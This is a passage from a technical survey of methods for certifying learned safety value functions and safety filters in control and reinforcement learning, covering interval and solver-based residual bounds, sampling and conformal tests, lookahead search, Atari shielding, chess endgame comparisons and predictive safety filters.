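Random samples can miss the largest residual, so a proof has to cover whole regions at once. One tool is interval arithmetic, which computes a range guaranteed to contain every value of an expression over a box. This range is usually wider than the true one. For $x - x^2$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1, while the true range is 0 to 0.25. Splitting the box in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.75, and further splits narrow it more. With twelve state variables and time, halving every side once produces 8,192 boxes.

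CARe uses the solver dReal to search for a state and time at which the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If dReal proves that none exists, the limit holds everywhere in the region. If it returns a counterexample, training resumes with extra samples near that point, and the solver then runs again. A counterexample can be spurious because dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, but a proof that none exists is valid.

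Solanki and colleagues tested this on a double integrator, a point on a line whose acceleration the controller sets. It has two state variables, and the horizon was one second. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 units. They lowered the error bound by a tenth after each success:

| Error bound tried | Further training | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
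| 0.27 | none | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | Counterexample |

The solver ran for about two and three quarter hours in total, and more training did not bring the residual low enough for the last bound. The example computes which states the point can reach from a disc of starting states. The function describing the disc is −0.5 at the centre and 0 at the edge, so shifting the threshold by 0.243 moves it by almost half of that range. Larger networks make the formulas harder to check, and Solanki and colleagues say this limits network size in practice.

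In *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to value functions learned by reinforcement learning. They use a discounted score that is negative while the system is in a target set and zero elsewhere. If each update of the exact value function multiplies errors by $\gamma$, and one update changes the network's output by at most $\varsigma$ at any state, the network's error is at most $\varsigma/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is about 20 times $\varsigma$ with their $\gamma$ of about 0.951 per step, and would be 1,000 times $\varsigma$ with $\gamma = 0.999$. They also prove a continuous-time version, in which the error is at most the residual divided by the discount rate. For a double integrator and a network with two layers of 40 units, they used dReal to prove that the residual was at most 0.1. The discount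 rate was 1 per second, so the error is at most 0.1.

With an error bound of 0.1, a network value below −0.1 proves that the controller can reach the target from that state. The method can never prove that the controller cannot reach the target from a given state, because that would require a network value above 0.1. The true value is never positive, so a network within 0.1 of it never exceeds 0.1. A smaller error bound would not change this. If the target were a failure set and an opponent were steering towards it, the method could prove that failure is unavoidable from some states, but it could not prove that any state is safe.

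A residual bound also applies only inside the region the solver checked. The network may be arbitrarily wrong outside it, so the error bound holds only if runs stay inside the region or there is a separate bound at its edge.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to make such checks practical for larger systems in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They use ordinary training, then adversarial training, and then training with verification built in. According to a later paper by Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, when the system is nonlinear, the resulting certificate holds only for a piecewise linear neural model of that system.

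Givens and colleagues train the network to keep its residual on the conservative side by a margin $\varepsilon$. The exact solution of their modified equation lies below the true value by at most $\varepsilon$ per second of remaining time. The margin also covers model error if it changes the Hamiltonian by at most $\varepsilon$. In every test, on four systems with 3 to 13 state variables, the method classified fewer doomed states as safe than the two methods they compared it with. But a trained network only approximates the exact solution, and they can only estimate its largest residual from samples, so the theorem does not prove that the trained network is safe.

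*HJ-Gauss* (2026) solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with random samples. It guarantees, with a stated probability that applies to all states at once, that every misclassified state has a computed value inside a declared band around zero. Part of the band's width comes from simplifying the equation, and more computation does not reduce that part.

### Simulating runs from random states

A sampling test draws $N$ independent states from the set that the network classifies as safe and runs the learned avoiding policy from each. If the policy fails from more than a share $\varepsilon$ of these states, the chance of seeing no failure is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. After $N$ runs without a failure, the failure probability is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ if

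$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta$ equal to one in a million, $N$ is 13,809, regardless of the number of state variables. Increasing the confidence by reducing $\beta$ to one in a trillion only doubles $N$, whereas reducing $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of its value multiplies $N$ by ten.

With $k$ failures among the $N$ runs, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\,\varepsilon^j (1-\varepsilon)^{N-j} \le \beta$$

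For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, one failure raises the requirement to about 16,700 runs, and ten failures raise it to about 34,400.

Like the simulated tests in the previous section, this test measures the failure region of the avoiding policy rather than the capture basin, and it covers only the disturbances included in the simulation.

### Choosing a threshold when some runs fail

If too many runs fail, an engineer can raise the threshold so that fewer states count as safe. It would be circular to pick a threshold that excludes every observed failure and then count the remaining runs as a clean test. Scenario optimization corrects for this by requiring more samples when the engineer uses them to choose more quantities. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the condition

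$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of quantities chosen. For a single threshold and the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ above, this gives about 29,600 runs.

When the samples come from a whole region, the guarantee limits the probability that a random state in that region is classified as safe but is actually unsafe. If only a tenth of the region is classified as safe, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per cent allows up to 1 per cent of the states in that tenth to be unsafe.

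Smith and colleagues first certify a cautious set for a drone-racing problem with twelve state variables. During the race, the drone tries to extend the set near its current position. It simulates runs from random states in a ball around the nearest point on the set's edge. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude the nearest failure and draws a new batch, repeating this until a batch has no failures. The guarantee is calculated as if that last batch were a fresh test of a fixed ball. Because the drone keeps testing new balls until one passes, the whole procedure can have a higher error rate than a single test. Smith and colleagues leave certifying the whole procedure to future work.

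Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, account for repeated attempts. To test 30 thresholds with a total error probability of $\beta$, they allow each test only $\beta/30$. The largest set that passes is then valid even though they chose it after seeing the results. Because the number of runs, $N$, depends on the logarithm of $\beta$, this correction adds only about a quarter to $N$ when $\beta$ is one in a million.

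Their robot has three state variables and must be able to reach a safe region within eight seconds without hitting an obstacle. Whenever it discovers a new obstacle, a network predicts a new value function, and simulated runs certify part of the predicted set. The runs contain no disturbance. Instead, the method reduces the margins by the largest distance that a disturbance could push the robot off course:

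$$r(t) = \bar d\, t + \tfrac{1}{2} v_{\max}\, \bar d_\theta\, t^2$$

Here $\bar d$ bounds the disturbance to the position and $\bar d_\theta$ bounds the disturbance to the turning rate. The recovery policy replays the controls from the undisturbed run without correcting for drift, so the allowance reaches about half a metre after eight seconds.

On the coarsest grid reported, prediction and certification together took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds for a grid solver. On the finest, they took 3.1 seconds, compared with 26. The certificate allowed a failure rate of 5 per cent, but every certified state was in the true set. The certified set covered about 78 per cent of the true set. In a separate test on maps with three obstacles, the network's predicted set before certification missed only about 1 per cent of the true set, so certification probably causes most of the shortfall.

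Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the size of the network's errors. The engineer runs the policy from $n$ random states and records each *overestimate*, the network's value minus the smallest margin in the run. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the new threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest overestimate, for example the 990th of 999 when $\alpha = 0.01$. If the calibration states and the new state are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the overestimate at the new state exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. A run from a state whose value is above the threshold can fail only if the overestimate there also exceeds the threshold.

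*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies both methods to learned tubes. The basic conformal probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate from any one set can be higher. With 999 runs and $\alpha = 0.001$, the threshold is the largest overestimate seen, and about 37 per cent of calibration sets leave a true error rate above 0.1 per cent. The test with 13,809 runs reduces that chance to one in a million.

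### Adjusting the threshold during operation

States along a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption and corrects the threshold as errors appear. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use it in a safety filter that chooses between a task policy and a learned avoiding policy. (Their tests use latent states, which a later section covers.)

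At each step the filter takes the network's value for the proposed action and subtracts an allowance based on past overestimates. If too little margin remains, it switches to the avoiding policy. One step later, it computes a new value from the state that followed. An error, $\text{err}_t = 1$, means that the overestimate exceeded the allowance. The filter then updates its permitted error rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

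Here $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. An error lowers $\alpha_t$, which increases the allowance. After $T$ steps, the average error rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \eta}{T\eta}$$

With $\alpha$, $\alpha_1$ and $\eta$ all at 0.05, the average can be as high as 25 per cent after 100 steps, 7 per cent after 1,000 and 5.2 per cent after 10,000.

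The errors can also come close together. If the network goes a long time without overestimating, $\alpha_t$ climbs to about 1 and the allowance drops to zero. The filter can then make about 20 errors in a row before the rule forces it to switch. At ten steps per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 40 metres during those 20 steps, and entering the basin once is enough for a crash.

The filter checks the network's value against a later value from the same network, so it may record no error if both are wrong in the same way. Huriot and colleagues describe the guarantee as soft and do not claim that the avoiding policy is safe. In their simulations, the adaptive filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

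### When the tested states are not the states that occur

| Check | What the claim covers | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Residual bound from a solver | Every state in the checked region | Failures caused by a wrong model |
| 13,809 runs without failure | A random state from the tested distribution | Failure from up to 1 in 1,000 such states |
| Conformal threshold | A random state, averaged over calibration sets | A higher error rate for the calibration set actually used |
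| Adaptive conformal inference | The average over a long run | Many errors in a row |

Suppose the avoiding policy fails from one in a million of the states classified as safe. A test with 13,809 random starts has a 98.6 per cent chance of missing all of these states. They hardly matter if future states are random too. But in the game between two aircraft, a pursuer who knows of them can steer the evader towards them, and the evader may then fail every time. More random tests would reduce $\varepsilon$ but would not limit how often the pursuer succeeds.

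The agent's own behaviour can have the same effect without an opponent. Suppose a network places the edge of the braking car's basin at 39 metres instead of 40. An engineer tests the states it classifies as safe at 20 m/s, choosing random distances between 39 and 200 metres. Only those between 39 and 40 metres are misclassified, about 0.6 per cent of the range, so a large enough test would correctly certify a failure rate below 1 per cent. But if a driver in a hurry uses the network as a safety filter and brakes only when the filter requires it, the car starts braking at 39 metres on every run and hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

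A safety filter tends to produce this situation because it lets the task policy act freely up to the edge of the estimated basin, where small errors in $V$ change the classification. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray's certificate applies to states drawn uniformly at random from a set, but their planner chooses which of those states the robot visits. All the visited states in their tests were in the true safe set, which is evidence about their planner, but the certificate would not guarantee the same result for another planner. Smith and colleagues reduce the mismatch by sampling from a ball around the drone's current position, although the states the drone visits are still not random draws from that ball.

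A valid residual bound holds throughout the checked region, no matter who chooses the state. The bound from adaptive conformal inference also holds, because it makes no assumption about how states arise, but an opponent can choose when the errors occur.

Testing on states from the agent's own runs would have exposed the fault at 39 metres. If the engineer then moves the threshold, the car starts braking at a different point, so the earlier runs no longer represent the states it will reach.

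## Searching a few steps ahead

An agent with a model of its dynamics can also check for danger before it acts, by simulating different actions over the next few steps and rejecting those that lead to failure. *H-step lookahead* classifies a state as safe if at least one sequence of $H$ actions keeps the system out of the failure set for all $H$ steps, and as doomed if every sequence fails.

### With an exact model, every error is optimistic

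Suppose the model is exact and there is no disturbance. Let $D_H$ be the set of states that H-step lookahead classifies as doomed. From these states, failure occurs within $H$ steps whatever the agent does, so $D_H$ is the backward reachable tube for $H$ steps.

If a state is in $D_H$, every sequence of $H$ actions leads to failure. Any policy produces some sequence, so every policy fails from that state, and the state is in the capture basin. Lookahead therefore never makes a conservative error. It can miss a doomed state only if the agent can put off failure there for more than $H$ steps. The maximum delay $H^*$ is the longest that any doomed state allows, so once $H$ reaches $H^*$ there is nothing left to miss:

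$$\mathcal{F} = D_0 \subseteq D_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq D_{H^*} = \text{Basin}$$

In the five-state graph, one-step lookahead classifies C as safe because the agent can still move to D. Two-step lookahead finds that both routes from C end in F.

To stay out of the basin, an agent has to search one step further than this. A two-step search from B doesn't rule out moving to C, because the agent can move through C to D without failing in those two steps. To check an action, the agent has to simulate the action and then $H^*$ more steps.

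Some systems have no finite $H^*$. The pencil balanced on its tip takes longer to fall the closer it starts to upright, so any finite horizon is too short for some starting tilts. Thomas and colleagues exclude such systems by assuming a single horizon within which every irrecoverable state leads to failure. They expect this horizon to be short in practice, such as the time a car needs to stop.

A fixed sequence of actions cannot react to disturbances. Suppose a gust pushes a drone left or right, and the drone must then steer the opposite way. No single sequence survives both gusts, but a pilot who reacts to the gust can survive either one. Requiring one sequence to survive every disturbance can therefore misclassify a safe state as one where failure is unavoidable. An exact search must branch on both actions and disturbances, which takes up to $(nm)^H$ runs for $n$ actions, $m$ disturbances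 and $H$ steps.

### The braking car with one to four seconds of warning

The car from the earlier sections travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The stationary Hamilton-Jacobi equation put the edge of its basin 40 metres from the wall. Under full braking, the car covers $20H - 2.5H^2$ metres in $H$ seconds, for $H$ up to the four seconds it needs to stop. An $H$-second lookahead classifies the car as doomed if the wall is within that distance.

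| Seconds ahead | Danger distance | Doomed distances missed | Speed at the wall if braking starts at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 m | 17.5 to 40 m | 15 m/s |
| 2 | 30 m | 30 to 40 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 | 37.5 m | 37.5 to 40 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 | 40 m | none | 0 m/s |

A one-second search raises the alarm only after the car has travelled 22.5 metres into the basin. Each added second of search helps less than the last, because a braking car covers less ground each second.

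A four-second search is long enough only at this speed. At 40 m/s the car needs eight seconds and 160 metres to stop, but a four-second search gives a danger distance of 120 metres. If the driver starts braking only at that distance, the car hits the wall at 20 m/s. A designer who chose the horizon for city traffic would get no warning that it is too short on a motorway. The discount factor in a learned value function can create the same kind of hidden limit.

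### Five steps ahead in Atari games

The emulator that runs an Atari 2600 game is also an exact model of it, so a program can use it to try out actions in advance. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not overheating the gun in *Assault* and not stepping off the court in *Double Dunk*. It tests seven trained agents on each property from 30 starting positions. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 held for every agent.

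The *bounded-prescience shield* is a safety filter that runs the emulator a few steps (H) ahead before each action and blocks any action that does not begin at least one safe path. It then picks the remaining action that the agent rates highest. If there is no safe path, it allows the agent's original choice.

With $n$ actions per step, a search $H$ steps ahead has up to $n^H$ paths to check. The console allows up to 18 actions, so there can be about 1.9 million paths for 5 steps and 3.6 trillion for 10. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's own policy first and needs only one safe path to accept an action. It has to check every path only when failure within the horizon is unavoidable.

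Giacobbe and colleagues tested a five-step shield on two of the agents, DQN and IQN. With the shield, both agents satisfied all the properties classed as *shallow*, meaning that a safe strategy still exists at most 10 frames before any violation. Overheating is shallow because the agent only has to stop firing to avoid it. But for 26 of the 43 properties with DQN and 21 with IQN, every run was unsafe both with and without the shield.

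One property in *Bowling* requires the ball to hit at least one pin. A miss happens hundreds of frames after the throw that caused it, so by the time a five-step search can detect the miss, no action can prevent it. A 200-step search would have to consider more than 10²⁵¹ paths.

On average, the shielded agents scored only slightly higher than the originals. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training for reward had not eliminated the violations.

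### Prediction errors that grow with the horizon

Most agents have no emulator of their surroundings and must learn a model from data. Small errors in each predicted step then add up. Suppose the model misplaces the next state by at most $e$, and two states a distance $r$ apart are at most $Lr$ apart after one step with the same action. After $H$ steps, the prediction is off by at most

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

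With $e$ equal to 1 centimetre and $L = 1.1$, this bound is 16 centimetres after 10 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. Thomas and colleagues point to another cause of such *compounding error*. The model takes its own imperfect predictions as inputs, and these may lie outside its training data.

Suppose the model assumes that the car brakes at 5 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The basin at 20 m/s then extends 50 metres from the wall. We can split the part that lookahead misses into the part due to the short search and the part due to the wrong model:

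| Seconds ahead | Danger distance | Missed because the search is short | Missed because the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 m | 32 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 18 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 37.5 m | 8 m | 4.5 m |
| 4 | 40 m | 2 m | 8 m |
| 5 | 40 m | 0 m | 10 m |

A longer search still helps here, but after five seconds the remaining 10 metres are all due to the model. If the model underestimated the brakes instead, its errors would be conservative.

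When a model's prediction errors can be either optimistic or pessimistic, searching over many action sequences favours the optimistic errors, just as picking the highest of several noisy value estimates does. If the model wrongly predicts that even one sequence avoids failure, that is enough for the search to classify a state as safe when failure is unavoidable.

*Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a level of model accuracy that is sufficient for estimating the probability that a fixed policy stays safe for $n$ steps. With enough simulated runs, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, with a stated confidence, if the model's predicted probability of every possible event in the next step is within $\epsilon/n$ of the true one. For $\epsilon = 0.09$, this allows a one-step error of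 0.6 percentage points for a 15-step horizon and 0.3 for a 30-step horizon. The number of runs needed does not depend on the horizon.

### Training on short imagined runs

Thomas and colleagues keep the horizon short to limit compounding error. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), predicts during training and does not search when it acts. It starts from states the agent has visited and runs the current policy for 10 steps in a learned model. It then trains the policy and a value network on both these imagined runs and real ones. Imagined failures incur the penalty $C$, so the agent can learn from some failures without experiencing them in the real environment.

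The penalty must satisfy the condition from the first section, which depends on $H^*$. Since $H^*$ is unknown, the designer has to guess it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, guessing 10 steps when the true delay is 500 would make the penalty more than a thousand times too small.

Their safety theorem requires a model that outputs a set $\hat T(s,a)$ of possible next states, and this set must always contain the true one. The learner assumes the worst state in the set:

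$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

In the failure set, every step earns $-C$ instead. The resulting estimate is never higher than the action's true value. The penalty is large enough that the true value of any action leading into the basin is below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, which is what the agent would get by earning the lowest reward forever. So if the estimate for some action reaches this threshold, that action is safe, and so is the action with the highest estimate.

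If no action reaches the threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen far from the observed states, where only a wide set is certain to contain the true next state. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. After a step with a high reward, the next state is safe, but every action available there may fall below the threshold.

The trained agents do not meet the theorem's conditions. SMBPO uses several neural networks that each predict the next state. It trains on the average over the networks instead of the minimum, because the minimum was probably too conservative and harmed exploration. Using the networks' mean predictions as the set would not satisfy the theorem either, because a few points will almost never include the exact next state.

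An appendix outlines an extension to random dynamics, but its condition for the penalty cannot be met as stated. An action is defined as irrecoverable if even the best continuation fails with probability at least $p$, and the assumption is that such an action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The formula for $C$ works only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. But $q$ cannot exceed $p$, as stated in the appendix, and $\gamma^H$ is below 1, so $q\gamma^H$ cannot be greater than $p$.

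They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots. Three must not fall over, and the fourth, a running cheetah, must not touch the ground with its head. Over five training runs, SMBPO earned average rewards similar to or higher than those of four safe-learning methods that use no model, with far fewer failures. The same algorithm without the penalty also learned quickly but failed more often. Raising $C$ by hand reduced failures further but slowed learning. A horizon of 10 steps worked slightly better than 5, but we cannot tell whether 10 was long enough without knowing $H^*$ for these robots.

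### A learned value at the end of the search

To account for failures beyond the horizon, a search can evaluate its last state with a learned value function $V_\theta$:

$$\tilde V(s_0) = \max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \min\big\{\, l(s_0), \dots, l(s_{H-1}),\; V_\theta(s_H) \big\}$$

The result is exact for any horizon if $V_\theta$ is exact. If $V_\theta$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state the search can reach, the result is off by at most $\varepsilon$, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot enlarge an error.

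The network from the previous section that learned $x - v^2/12$ for the braking car places the edge of the basin at 33.3 metres instead of 40. Searching one second ahead with an exact model before applying the network moves the edge to 36.3 metres, and searching two seconds ahead moves it to 38.3. Plain lookahead gave 17.5 and 30 metres for the same horizons, so even a mediocre value function helps a lot.

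But the errors are no longer always optimistic. If the network had learned the overcautious $x - v^2/8$, a one-second search would put the edge at 45.6 metres. Any guarantee now depends on what is known about $V_\theta$ at the states where the search ends. The next section covers searches that must end in a set already known to be safe.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) combines a learned model with a learned value of this kind. Its motivating example is a robot that looks two squares ahead and steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in a pool of acid. The robot could avoid this by searching further ahead or by using a network that has learned that the belt itself is dangerous.

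Before each action, their shield simulates 512 runs of the agent's task policy in a learned world model, each 15 steps long. A *safety critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of violations, extends the check to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. If fewer than 99 per cent of the runs count as safe, meaning six or more are unsafe, a backup policy trained to minimise violations takes over.

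Even with a perfect world model, this check can flag a state from which another policy would survive, because it simulates the task policy and doesn't search for the best actions. It can also miss failures that come after the 30th step. To avoid excessive caution, the method trains two critics and uses the lower of their cost estimates.

They compared training with and without the shield on two games:

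| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| *Seaquest* | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27 per cent in *Assault* and by 69 per cent in *Seaquest*. Each figure comes from a single, shorter than usual training run, and Goodall and Belardinelli call the results preliminary. Training runs of the same method can differ a lot, so the changes in score in particular could be due to chance.

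### Comparing search with exact endgame tables

In chess, we can measure how many errors a search corrects, because *endgame tables* list the exact outcome under perfect play for positions with few pieces. Programs compute these outcomes backward from the final positions, much as we did on the five-state graph. If losing is the failure, the lost positions are the capture basin. The tables grow quickly with the number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that a set of seven-piece tables takes up more than a hundred terabytes.

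*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tests Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on the game-playing system AlphaZero. Leela's network has a policy output that suggests moves and a value output that evaluates positions. *Monte Carlo tree search* uses both outputs to build a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. Unlike H-step lookahead, it does not try every sequence of moves.

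They tested about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results for all types of endgame gives these totals:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Strong | 47,586 | 714 |

Search removed 92 per cent of the weak network's mistakes and 98.5 per cent of the strong network's, leaving the strong network with one mistake in about 29,000 positions. The strong network without search still made far fewer mistakes than the weak network with search.

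For queen against rook, Haque and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by the number of moves to checkmate. With search, no mistakes remained in the positions closest to mate, as we would expect from a limited lookahead. But among the more distant positions, the error rate did not simply rise with distance.

A short search can also replace a correct choice with a worse one. In one position, the network alone chose a pawn move that wins. With up to 1,600 simulations, the program instead chose a king move that only draws, because the value output overrated that move. The search found the win with about 2,700 simulations. In another position, the network alone chose the wrong move, and so did the search until it reached about 12,000 simulations.

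The way a search combines a network's value estimates affects how much errors in those estimates matter. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that taking exact minimums and maximums passes the network's largest errors up to the current position. Monte Carlo search averages over many positions, so errors tend to cancel. But averaging can hide a single good reply by the opponent. If nine replies lead to a win for us (+1) and the tenth to a loss (−1), the plain average is 0.8, although the position is lost. The search has to simulate the tenth reply enough times for its estimate to reflect the loss.

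*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to another leading program, Stockfish, and to a sample of positions with five pieces. Without search, the two programs made mistakes in 1.1 to 1.7 per cent of positions. Searching 400 positions before each move clearly reduced both programs' mistakes in the four types of endgame tested.

An agent that plays well with search can still have a value function that misjudges which states make failure unavoidable. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero until it played optimally in a game that perfect players tie. In many positions, its policy chose a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero played considerably worse when it had to choose moves without search.

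Search also corrects much less in some games than in chess endgames. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero-style agents with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing blocks of squares from a board, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. The agents played 60 full games against themselves in each setting:

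| Game | Optimal moves, standard training | Optimal moves, training with solver labels | Games without a mistake, standard | Games without a mistake, solver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

In Chomp, a non-optimal move gives the opponent a won position. The Connect Four solver also scores how quickly a player wins, so some of the mistakes in that game may only have delayed a win. This makes the percentages hard to compare with the chess results.

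The agents trained with solver labels used the same search method and budget as the others, so their improvement came from a better network rather than from looking further ahead. The improvement did not carry over fully to unfamiliar positions. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the agent that had played 60 perfect games chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play. The standard agents on the rectangular boards played reliably only late in the game, when few squares were left.

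## Lookahead that must end in a known safe set

A plan that avoids failure for $H$ steps can still end in a state from which failure is unavoidable, so plain lookahead makes optimistic errors. Requiring the plan to also end in a *terminal safe set* makes the errors pessimistic instead. Such a set consists of states in which a known policy can keep the agent forever without failure. For the car, it can be the set of states in which the car is stopped short of the wall, because the brakes can hold it there.

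If the model is exact, such a plan proves that its first state is safe, since the agent can follow the plan and then remain in the terminal set. The search can now make only conservative errors. It rejects a safe state if no plan from there reaches the terminal set within $H$ steps. For the car at 20 m/s with brakes that give 5 m/s², the two searches accept these distances from the wall:

| Seconds ahead | Plain lookahead | Lookahead that must end at a standstill |
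|---|---|---|
| 1 | beyond 17.5 m | none |
| 2 | beyond 30 m | none |
| 3 | beyond 37.5 m | none |
| 4 | beyond 40 m | beyond 40 m |

The car needs four seconds to stop, so a three-second search rejects it even a kilometre from the wall. The horizon therefore limits the car's speed to 5 m/s for each second of search. A larger terminal set raises that limit. If the set also contains every state at up to 10 m/s from which full braking stops the car before the wall, a two-second search is enough at 20 m/s.

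The two searches can also be used together. If every sequence of actions fails within the horizon, the state is in the capture basin. If at least one sequence ends in the terminal set, the state is safe. If neither holds, the horizon is too short to decide.

### Why the filter always has a plan

Let $S$ be the terminal safe set, which contains no failure states, and let $\kappa$ be a policy that keeps the system in $S$, so that $f(s,\kappa(s))$ is in $S$ for every $s$ in $S$. A safety filter stores a plan $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$ that leads from the current state to $S$ without failure. When the agent proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and looks for a new $H$-step plan from there. If it finds one, it accepts the action and stores the new plan. Otherwise it applies $a_0$ from the old plan.

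We can prove by induction that the filter always has a plan. It has one at the start by assumption. If it has one at time $t$ and accepts the agent's action, it has just found a plan for time $t+1$. If it rejects the action, the system moves one step along the old plan. Let $s_H$ be the state in which that plan ends. From the new state, the filter can use

$$a_1,\; a_2,\; \dots,\; a_{H-1},\; \kappa(s_H)$$

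The rest of the old plan brings the system into $S$, and the last action keeps it there. Together these actions form another $H$-step plan, so the filter has a plan at time $t+1$ in both cases. No plan starts from or passes through a failure state, so the system never fails.

Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. The proof makes no assumption about the agent, which could be an untrained network. The search for new plans doesn't have to be thorough, because overlooking a plan only makes the filter reject an action it could have accepted.

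### Changing the agent's action as little as possible

A *predictive safety filter* finds the plan by solving an optimization problem. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed it for nonlinear systems. With an exact model, the filter solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \|a_0 - a_{\text{agent}}\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i,a_i),\quad s_i \notin \mathcal{F},\quad a_i \in \mathcal{A}\quad (i = 0,\dots,H-1), \qquad s_H \in S$$

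Here $s_0$ is the current state, $a_{\text{agent}}$ is the action the agent proposes and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed actions. If the proposed action can begin a valid plan, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the closest action that can begin a valid plan.

For example, suppose a driver 41 metres from the wall at 20 m/s wants to coast for another tenth of a second. The car would then be 39 metres away at the same speed, too close to stop in time. With a horizon of at least four seconds, the filter instead brakes at about 2.5 m/s² for this step. This puts the car at the edge of the basin, and it has to brake fully from the next step.

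The terminal set can include states in which the system is still moving. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) use states in which a miniature race car is close to the centre line, faces forward and can keep following the track under a simple controller. Memory and processing time limit the horizon, so they enlarge the terminal set instead. They tested the filter on a real miniature car, driven by humans and by a network trained by imitation. Near the track limits, the filter's commands could fluctuate rapidly, so they added a small penalty for changing the controls quickly.

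Such a filter can also improve performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, a 2025 paper on drifting cars, adding a filter to a learned planner reduced the mean heading error by 41.7 per cent and the mean sideways deviation by 26 per cent.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, leave out the terminal set. In their parking simulation, the car reaches any commanded speed within one step of 0.1 seconds, so it can stop almost at once. The maximum delay $H^*$ is therefore one step, and plain lookahead over 10 or 20 steps is long enough. With their filter, which considers four candidate routes together, the car reached a parking space in 98 of 100 runs with 10 steps and in 99 with 20, without a collision. These results don't show that the filter would be safe for a car that takes longer to stop.

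A filter that followed only the most likely route also stayed safe but often got stuck. When a wall blocked that route, the filter never reached a parking space in 50 runs. Without the wall, it stalled with a 10-step lookahead but succeeded in all 50 runs with a 20-step lookahead.

### Simulating one fallback policy

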